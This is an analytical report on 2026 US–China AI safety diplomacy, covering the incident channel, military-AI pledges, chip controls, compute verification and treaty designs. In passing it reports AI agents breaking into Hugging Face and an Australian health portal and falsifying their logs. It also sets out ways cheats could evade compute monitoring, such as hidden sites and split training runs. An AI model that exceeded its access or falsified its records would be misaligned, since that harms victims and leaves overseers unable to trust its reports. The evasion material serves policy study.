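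The two names could cause trouble later because superintelligence in the usual sense does not yet exist. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital's computers, a lawyer could argue that the American text did not cover the break-in, since the agent was not superintelligent. The governments could prevent this argument with a one-line definition.

InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no date for the channel to open. The White House also did not explain what would count as an incident or what information each side would share. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that China said the next talks would take place in November, while the White House said "by November".

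The same day, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at one to two years, compared with Finke's estimate of seven months, and didn't want to share it. Chinese commentators had offered the opposite explanation in July, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

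### Shenzhen and the military promise

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The account did not mention American chip restrictions. In public, the two presidents took opposite positions on regulation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and calls AI "almost completely good", though he also says "we have to be careful".

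The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares Bessent's claim with the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which named no limits on military systems.

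Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. His account is consistent with Xi's general call for human control, and a leader might accept something in a private meeting that his ministry would rather not publish. But Bessent said at one point that the promise covered "any military decisions", and at another that it covered only "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to follow, while the second might cover only the order to start a war.

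Bessent also did not explain how much a human has to do. An officer could approve a whole operation or every strike within it. If an AI system proposed 500 targets and one officer had ten hours to approve them, the officer would have 72 seconds for each, yet a human would have been "involved" in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI partly so that it can act faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If one army does this, its rival has a reason to do the same.

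Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance may be harder to verify than it is for nuclear weapons, because a software change can switch a drone between human and autonomous control. The two militaries could still exchange written definitions of a "major military action", which would reveal few secrets and at least show whether Trump and Xi had agreed on the same thing.

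### The November talks and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the second round of AI talks took place. In September, Bessent expected it to happen in Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News, later gave the date as 27 November, eight days after the presidents met. On 24 November, a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the talks as due that month. By contrast, the two governments' new working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

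Nothing public suggests that the incident channel is working either. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a direct line for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a system for sharing information about incidents, which is a weaker commitment than establishing one.

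The 1963 hotline was working about ten weeks after Washington and Moscow agreed to it. By 5 December 2026, the same time had passed since the Washington summit. A secret AI channel could exist, since governments don't always publicise such things. The channel should not need much equipment, but deciding what to send through it is harder.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would still have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would need technical staff to judge whether an incident met it. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental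 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition. No federal law requires AI companies to report such incidents, and the state laws probably do not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, the American official on the line might have first heard about it from Beijing. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents to the federal government, so this part of the agreement with China depends partly on Congress. In the meantime, an executive order could ask companies to report voluntarily.

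Warnings sent through a channel also have to be believed. Melanie Sisson, another Brookings scholar, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The main purpose of a warning would be to persuade the other side that an incident was an accident. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so a message alone proves little. The sender could support its claim with records of what the agents did, but these might reveal a model's abilities or a company's methods, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The records could also be wrong. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their logs, so even an honest government could pass on false ones.

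Still, an early warning could help before anyone has proof. The other government would know which computers to disconnect. And if a country regularly reported small incidents, its rival would have some reason to believe it about a large one. This is a good argument for a low threshold for reporting, because officials who use a channel only in a catastrophe have no chance to learn how the other side behaves.

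### Chips, Nvidia and Congress

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the dispute has continued alongside the talks. But in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. Bessent attributes the lack of sales to weak Chinese demand, as China tries to build its own chips.

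The restrictions also had a gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in a data centre in a third country. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Beijing then left chips out of its account of the presidents' meeting, which suggests that it wanted to protect the talks from the dispute. On 1 December, however, its commerce ministry condemned the rule, along with American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

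A scandal at Nvidia intensified the debate in Washington. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Investigators already suspected Megaspeed of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think secrets had leaked.

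Bessent said the affair did not come up when Trump met Xi. It has had a larger effect on Congress. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. Republican leaders had considered attaching their moratorium on state AI laws to the defence bill a year earlier, but the chip proposals have much broader support. One of them, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop Chinese companies from ever buying the best chips or renting time on them from abroad.

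A permanent ban on chip sales to China would limit what a president could offer in a negotiation. The Commerce Department can now loosen or tighten export licences, so Trump could trade access to chips for Chinese promises on safety. If the ban were written into law, he would need Congress to change it, and China would know how unlikely that was. Supporters of a ban would reply that Trump has already been too willing to make such trades, and that chips cannot be taken back once sold, even if China breaks its promises. Both points are reasonable, and Congress could address them by letting the president relax the ban only under a verified agreement on AI. He could then still offer chips, but not in exchange for unverified promises.

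It is harder to judge whether the export controls make cooperation on safety less likely. A News reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models. Chan thinks Trump's confidence gives him room to approve the discussions, so a larger American lead may make him more relaxed about talking. But the controls also give China a reason to suspect that safety is another excuse to hold it back, and they push Chinese companies towards chips that Washington does not control. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, while DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is reportedly using Huawei's. If this works, the United States will have less leverage, so an offer to relax the controls may be worth more to China now than in a few years.

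On 3 December Huang told Congress that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia has started to require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips. A safety agreement that limited computing power would also depend on knowing where the chips are, so location checks meant to keep chips out of China could eventually help each country check the other's data centres.

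### What China says it wants

China's official position is that AI should stay under human control and that the two countries should cooperate to keep it there. After the September summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, warned about loss of control over AI. The essay does not bind the government, but it makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise.

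The most detailed description of China's aims for the November talks came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state media, and appeared in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed three aims. The two countries would define and grade AI risks, so that both meant the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if one side failed to report. They would give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

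The first two Chinese aims fit well with what Bessent described, though the second is stricter than anything the White House has published. The third resembles China's long-standing preference for the UN, and Trump is unlikely to accept it because he opposes global rules. Bessent also wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could start with the first Chinese aim, because one side's test results mean little to the other until both agree on which results are dangerous.

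People who doubt China's sincerity can point out that China is behind the United States and would benefit if the United States slowed down. Trump made this argument in September. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the two countries' rivalry leaves little room for further agreement. He argues that China trails the United States closely enough to believe it can catch up. This gives China a reason to avoid limits on itself as well as to seek them for others.

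A government can have a selfish reason for a proposal and still mean it. The incident rules that Yuyuan Tantian described would oblige China to reveal its own failures, which would be hard for a government that usually hides them. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking, and these would reduce Chinese companies' sales. Neither proposal is strong evidence of China's sincerity until China acts on it. A better test, for both China and the United States, would be whether each reports an incident at one of its own companies before foreigners discover it.

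### Statement, forum, rule or body

The United States and China have made statements on AI and opened a forum, which are two of the four categories used to distinguish institutions from lesser arrangements. They do not yet have the other two, a working rule and a body with staff.

| Agreement | First agreed | Who reported it | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | November 2023 | Both governments | Forum | Met once, in May 2024 |
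| Human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments | Statement | No means of checking |
| AI or Super Intelligence Dialogue | May 2026 | Both governments | Forum | Met in September; second round unclear |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both governments | Could become a rule | No public definition, staff or opening date |
| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | Bessent; not in the Chinese account | Spoken statement | No agreed definition |

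The incident channel has the best chance of becoming an institution. It would need a written list of reportable incidents, a time limit, named offices at each end and a regular test message. None of this requires a treaty, which would need the votes of 67 senators. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed to two of the gaps when he asked how the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel. The American testing centre, CAISSI, has people who could judge whether an incident was serious, but it has lost much of its influence and its leadership is unsettled.

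Placing the AI talks inside the trade mechanism has helped them start quickly, because the delegations, the schedule and the working relationship between Bessent and He already existed. But neither official leads a security agency or a testing body, and both must also negotiate tariffs at the same meetings. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the AI talks could stop if it collapses.

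### Two presidents and their successors

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times. That dependence on the two leaders is the weakness in what they have built. Trump has to leave office in January 2029, and the talks that Biden and Xi arranged did not continue under the next president. After the single Geneva meeting, 28 months passed before the two governments held another dialogue on AI.

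The new arrangement may be a little sturdier. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thinks its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management shows an effort to keep relations stable beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi also agreed to create in May, now has a farm group that meets without them. George Chen, a consultant on technology policy, thinks agriculture is an easier place to start and that progress there could build trust. Whether that trust would extend to AI is less certain, because selling more soybeans does not require either side to reveal what its models can do.

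Obama and Xi's 2014 climate announcement also began as a personal agreement, but the Paris Agreement soon turned parts of it into procedures that could operate without either leader. Officials working on AI have no equivalent procedures yet. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity "to reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute".

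Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to publish the definition of an incident and the names of the two offices that will handle the alerts. If officials on both sides started exchanging test messages in January, they would have two years to make using the channel routine before a new American president decided whether to keep it.

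## Whether US–China cooperation is required

A working incident channel would let the United States and China warn each other about dangerous models, but it would not stop either of them from building one. Many people who want limits on AI development think that both countries have to accept them. Their argument runs:

1. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power and build most of the leading models.
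2. The gravest harms from AI cross borders.
3. Neither country will hold back alone, for fear of losing ground to the other.
4. Adequate limits on AI therefore need both countries.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given much the same reason for not slowing down: "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (quoted in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*).

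### Chips and leading models

The claim about computing power is true mostly because of the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide that attributes only 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China. The count may miss some smuggled chips, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. China still matters despite its small share, because its companies do a lot with the chips they have. Finke and others estimate that Chinese models are only six or seven months behind American ones.

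Other countries also control much of the production of AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits, and two of the three makers of the fast memory they use are South Korean. If Washington and Beijing agreed to track chips, they would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan's involvement would be awkward, since Beijing claims the island and does not recognise its government. US–China cooperation would therefore not be enough, though it may still be necessary. Suppliers can refuse to sell China more chips, but they cannot take back the ones it has or stop it from making its own.

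### Harms that cross borders

*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites harm spreading across borders as one of the main reasons to prefer treaties to national law. In a small example reported by VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But an American company built that agent, so American rules could have prevented the breach without China's help. The US and China both need to set limits only when companies in both countries can cause the harm, wherever the victims live.

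The most serious dangers often require US–China cooperation, or soon will. If an American model can help someone design a virus, a Chinese model will probably be able to do so within a year. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it.

### Holding back alone

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported that both American and Chinese legislators seemed to be retreating from their more ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind. Yet California, New York and the EU all regulated frontier developers without waiting for China. They could do so because publishing a safety plan places very little burden on a company. Governments will accept such light restrictions on their own, so US–China cooperation is required only for restrictions that would make them less competitive.

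The longer a country pauses AI development, the more of its lead it loses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

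Whether US–China cooperation is required therefore depends largely on what "adequate" means. If a developer needs three months to fix a dangerous model, the United States can order the delay alone and still be ahead afterwards. An eighteen-month delay requires China's cooperation, and the decades-long delay that Scher and colleagues want requires cooperation from almost every country.

### What each side gains by racing

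An example with invented numbers shows why a long pause is hard to agree on. Suppose each country either restrains its developers or lets them race. If both restrain, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5.

Racing is then the better choice for the United States whatever China does. If China restrains, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. China can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by restraining. Promises to restrain do not help, because a country that believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own.

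Now suppose that inspectors and penalties cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. If the United States thinks that China will restrain with probability *p*, it can expect

restraint: 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Restraint has a higher expected payoff than racing when *p* is above two-thirds. At 80%, the expected payoff is 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for racing. At 50%, it is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing, so two governments that distrust each other enough will still race, even with inspectors in place.

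Inspectors do not have to catch everyone. Suppose that a country racing alone gets 1 if they catch it and 5 if they don't.

| Chance of catching a lone racer | Average payoff for racing alone | How sure each side must be that the other will restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No level of confidence is enough |
| 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 75% | 2 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 40% |

Inspections that miss half of all violations may be good enough if the penalty is heavy and the two sides trust each other a little. How much doubt to accept is a political choice. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, makes this point about the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, in which neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a technical expert.

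The example also treats the two countries as equals, which they are not. President Trump says America is well ahead. If he expects to win, he might value a race at 4.5, more than the 4 he would get from mutual restraint. He would then have no reason to sign an agreement, however well inspectors could enforce it. By contrast, a leader who thought an uncontrolled superintelligence might destroy its makers could value racing alone at 3 or less, even without penalties. Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for inspections. Scher and colleagues are counting on this, since they concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

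### How verification might work

Verification has to show that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not hiding more. Most proposals start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to find rogue data centres later. Governments would have to declare the chips they already had, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones.

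It is harder to check what the chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do it:

1. Equipment in the company's data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each program and set of data. This is a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The company later sends the originals to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
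3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the codes. If the company has changed anything, they will not match.
4. The computers test whether the work followed the rules and release only the answer.

Soviet leaders rejected nuclear inspections partly because inspectors would have seen too much. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that verification tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. If the tools work, they would improve on nuclear inspection.

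The codes are useful only if they cover everything the chips did. Some AI chips already have security features that could produce them. Another option is to tap the cables between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to do this, but it is so far only a schematic design. Electricity offers a separate check, because chips that are secretly training a model draw power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including while it trained a model but its declared work was serving users. Experiments like this are far smaller in scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

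Small errors in the totals could hide a large training run. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator can account for 7 million. The missing 200,000 chip-hours are less than 3% of the total, so a power meter with a 3% error might not reveal them. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, the missing chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require official approval for any training run above 10²² operations, about a thirtieth of that.

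Baker and colleagues also suggest relying on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. These methods need little new technology and could reveal what machines miss, such as a meeting where managers agreed to cheat. They work less well where whistleblowers have nowhere safe to go.

The number of inspections looks manageable if only large data centres are covered. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Inspecting all of them would be roughly as large a job as the IAEA's. But by the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and there are probably more in both size ranges now.

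### What inspectors could miss

A hidden data centre is probably the hardest thing to find, and smaller sites are harder to find than larger ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the training speed assumed above.

| Hidden site, in H100s | How visible it is if nobody disguises it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites should find it | 7 hours | 29 days |
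| 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it by its large cooling plant | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Its cooling units look like a hospital's or a supermarket's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 79 years |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government disguised it. They think perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner, which sets a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding.

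A lower limit is therefore harder to police. The FRONTIER Act uses a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and a cheat would need a large and fairly visible site to reach that in a year. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴, which a container of chips could exceed in under ten months. They want the lower limit partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also note that the number of operations needed for a given ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need about a ninth as many in two years, and the hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in about one month instead of nine and a half months.

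Cheating might not require a secret building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how someone could split a training run between several cloud providers and keep each part below the level that triggers a report. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, though such models are far from the frontier. A company could also train a large model legally, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below the limit. Programs that recognise AI training have been 95% accurate when operators cooperate, but Ansari found no systematic test of their accuracy when someone is trying to avoid detection.

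Rules on weapons that use AI are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of serious effort, governments would have only a limited ability to do it. If they are right, any promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be hard to verify.

### When the tools would be ready

| Method | Estimated time to readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Ready now | Ansari |
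| Whistleblower programmes | Ready now, though how well they would work is unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| New devices attached to existing data centres | Perhaps several months of focused work to design, build and install | Harack and colleagues |
| Reliable checks on all data-centre computing | A few years, or within five, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New meters built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely | Ansari |

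If work on the chip meters had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Harack and colleagues' five-year timeline would end in mid-2030 if governments had started when the report came out, but they mostly did not. IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of AI verification. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build verification tools, so that governments could "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

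In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya reports that mainland China has essentially no community of researchers working on AI verification for treaties. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a verification device in their data centres that only Americans know how to inspect.

None of this makes an agreement by the end of 2027 technically impossible, but it would have to be crude. It is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only the kinds of work it is allowed to do. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Governments would find a full pause much harder to accept, since it would also halt the ordinary uses that people pay for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that waiting could also make verification harder, because highly capable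 AI may help cheats defeat the checks.

### Three designs for a treaty

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reflects the institute's view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would form an executive council, and other countries would join later. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than the 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, members could disrupt the project.

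The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because a single discovery can undo a limit on computing power. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The ban is logically consistent, but it is the least enforceable part of the plan. Inspectors would have to interview thousands or tens of thousands of researchers about what they were thinking, because ideas don't use electricity that inspectors could detect. A staged version of the plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing would fit in that first stage.

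*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty, which would let companies train models above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were too high. The treaty would cost companies much less than a ban, so governments should find it easier to sign. However, it depends heavily on the audits, and the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

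Much would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. One researcher cited in the paper wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while others want developers to show that it is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, the model goes ahead under the first rule and stops under the second. Negotiators could therefore agree on every test and still have different treaties in mind. China is also outside the existing network of institutes, and would be very unlikely to let that network pause a Chinese project unless China joined.

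Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, starting with national law and extending internationally. National regulators would license large training runs, and an international agency would check the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified regulators import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would build frontier models in a joint public-private project, and would seek agreements with adversaries as the last step.

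Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, which the other two designs mostly lack. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The plan can also begin without China. But Belfield expects it to take years or decades, and by then China may no longer need imported chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some limits into hardware, with chips that cannot exceed a set number of operations. The paper acknowledges that not all of this is ready to deploy. Ansari objects that remote shutdown and similar controls would give great power to the few countries that make chips. China would presumably not buy chips that the US government could switch off.

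### Managing without China

Domestic rules have the large advantage that a government can enforce them today. IFP notes that the threat of legal action may be enough, without new technology. American law would also apply to most of the companies with the strongest models, including the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face. But a Chinese model with similar abilities would arrive about half a year later than an American one. That delay is still useful if defenders can use it to fix the software the model could attack. It helps much less against an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute.

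An allied coalition could widen its lead over China by refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines. Members could also hold one another's companies to the same rules, so that none lost business to companies in a laxer allied country. Ansari cites a study that modelled export controls as a game between rivals and found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. Allies might accept that risk if they needed the lead for only a few years. But even a successful coalition would have no right to inspect anything in China.

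Some people want the United States to build superintelligence first, in a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things such a project would have to do: stay ahead, overcome any technical limits, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, keep control of the AI, turn its advantage into a decisive one, and prevent anyone from using the AI to seize power. If each had an 80% chance and the chances were independent, the project would succeed about 21% of the time. This is a little unfair, since a treaty also has many steps and the same arithmetic would count against it. Barnett and Scher work at the same institute as the drafters of the November 2025 agreement, and they favour a halt. Their best point is that winning the race does not help a country control the AI it has built.

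IFP suggests using a lead more modestly, to gain time and bargaining power while also talking to China about shared guidelines. The two aims can support each other, but they also conflict. A bigger lead gives the United States more to trade but makes American leaders more confident of winning, and so less inclined to trade it.

Another option is the mutual threat of sabotage that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In the payoff example, sabotage is a penalty that could cut the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. It requires no signed agreement, which is attractive when governments can't agree on much.

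Without a treaty, however, neither side would have a right to inspect the other. Barnett and Scher explain that security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough for a rival state to see inside and do damage. A government seems unlikely to keep its security at that level on purpose. Large data centres are easy to watch and attack today, but the threat of attack would be much weaker if a small hidden site became enough to develop advanced AI. A country could also mistakenly bomb or hack a data centre that was training a model to design medicines, and its rival might retaliate. The two powers could reduce that danger by telling each other which projects they would attack and which they would leave alone, but this would itself be a kind of cooperation.

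### Which goals need both countries

| Goal | Is US–China cooperation necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test American models before release | No | American law reaches the companies |
| Protect people from biased hiring systems and fake images | No | Each country can set rules for systems used there |
| Repair weak software in hospitals and power grids | No | Each country can defend its own |
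| Delay a dangerous American model by a few months | No | The delay is shorter than the American lead |
| Tell an accident from an attack | Helpful | A country can investigate alone, but more slowly |
| Track AI chips | Helpful | Suppliers can follow their exports, but not chips made in China |
| Keep dangerous models away from criminals | Helpful now, probably necessary soon | Either country's companies could publish such a model |
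| Hold back frontier AI for longer than the American lead | Necessary | China would catch up and pass |
| Keep humans in control of both countries' weapons | Necessary | Neither army will accept being slower alone |

Most of what legislators have debated since 2023 falls in the first four rows, so "China won't do it" is usually a poor reason to vote against a testing law, though it is a much better reason to oppose an open-ended American pause.

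Even where both countries are necessary, one of them can start the work. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI workloads on small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements about how they will use the chips. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest could start without a Chinese team, though having one would make it more useful.
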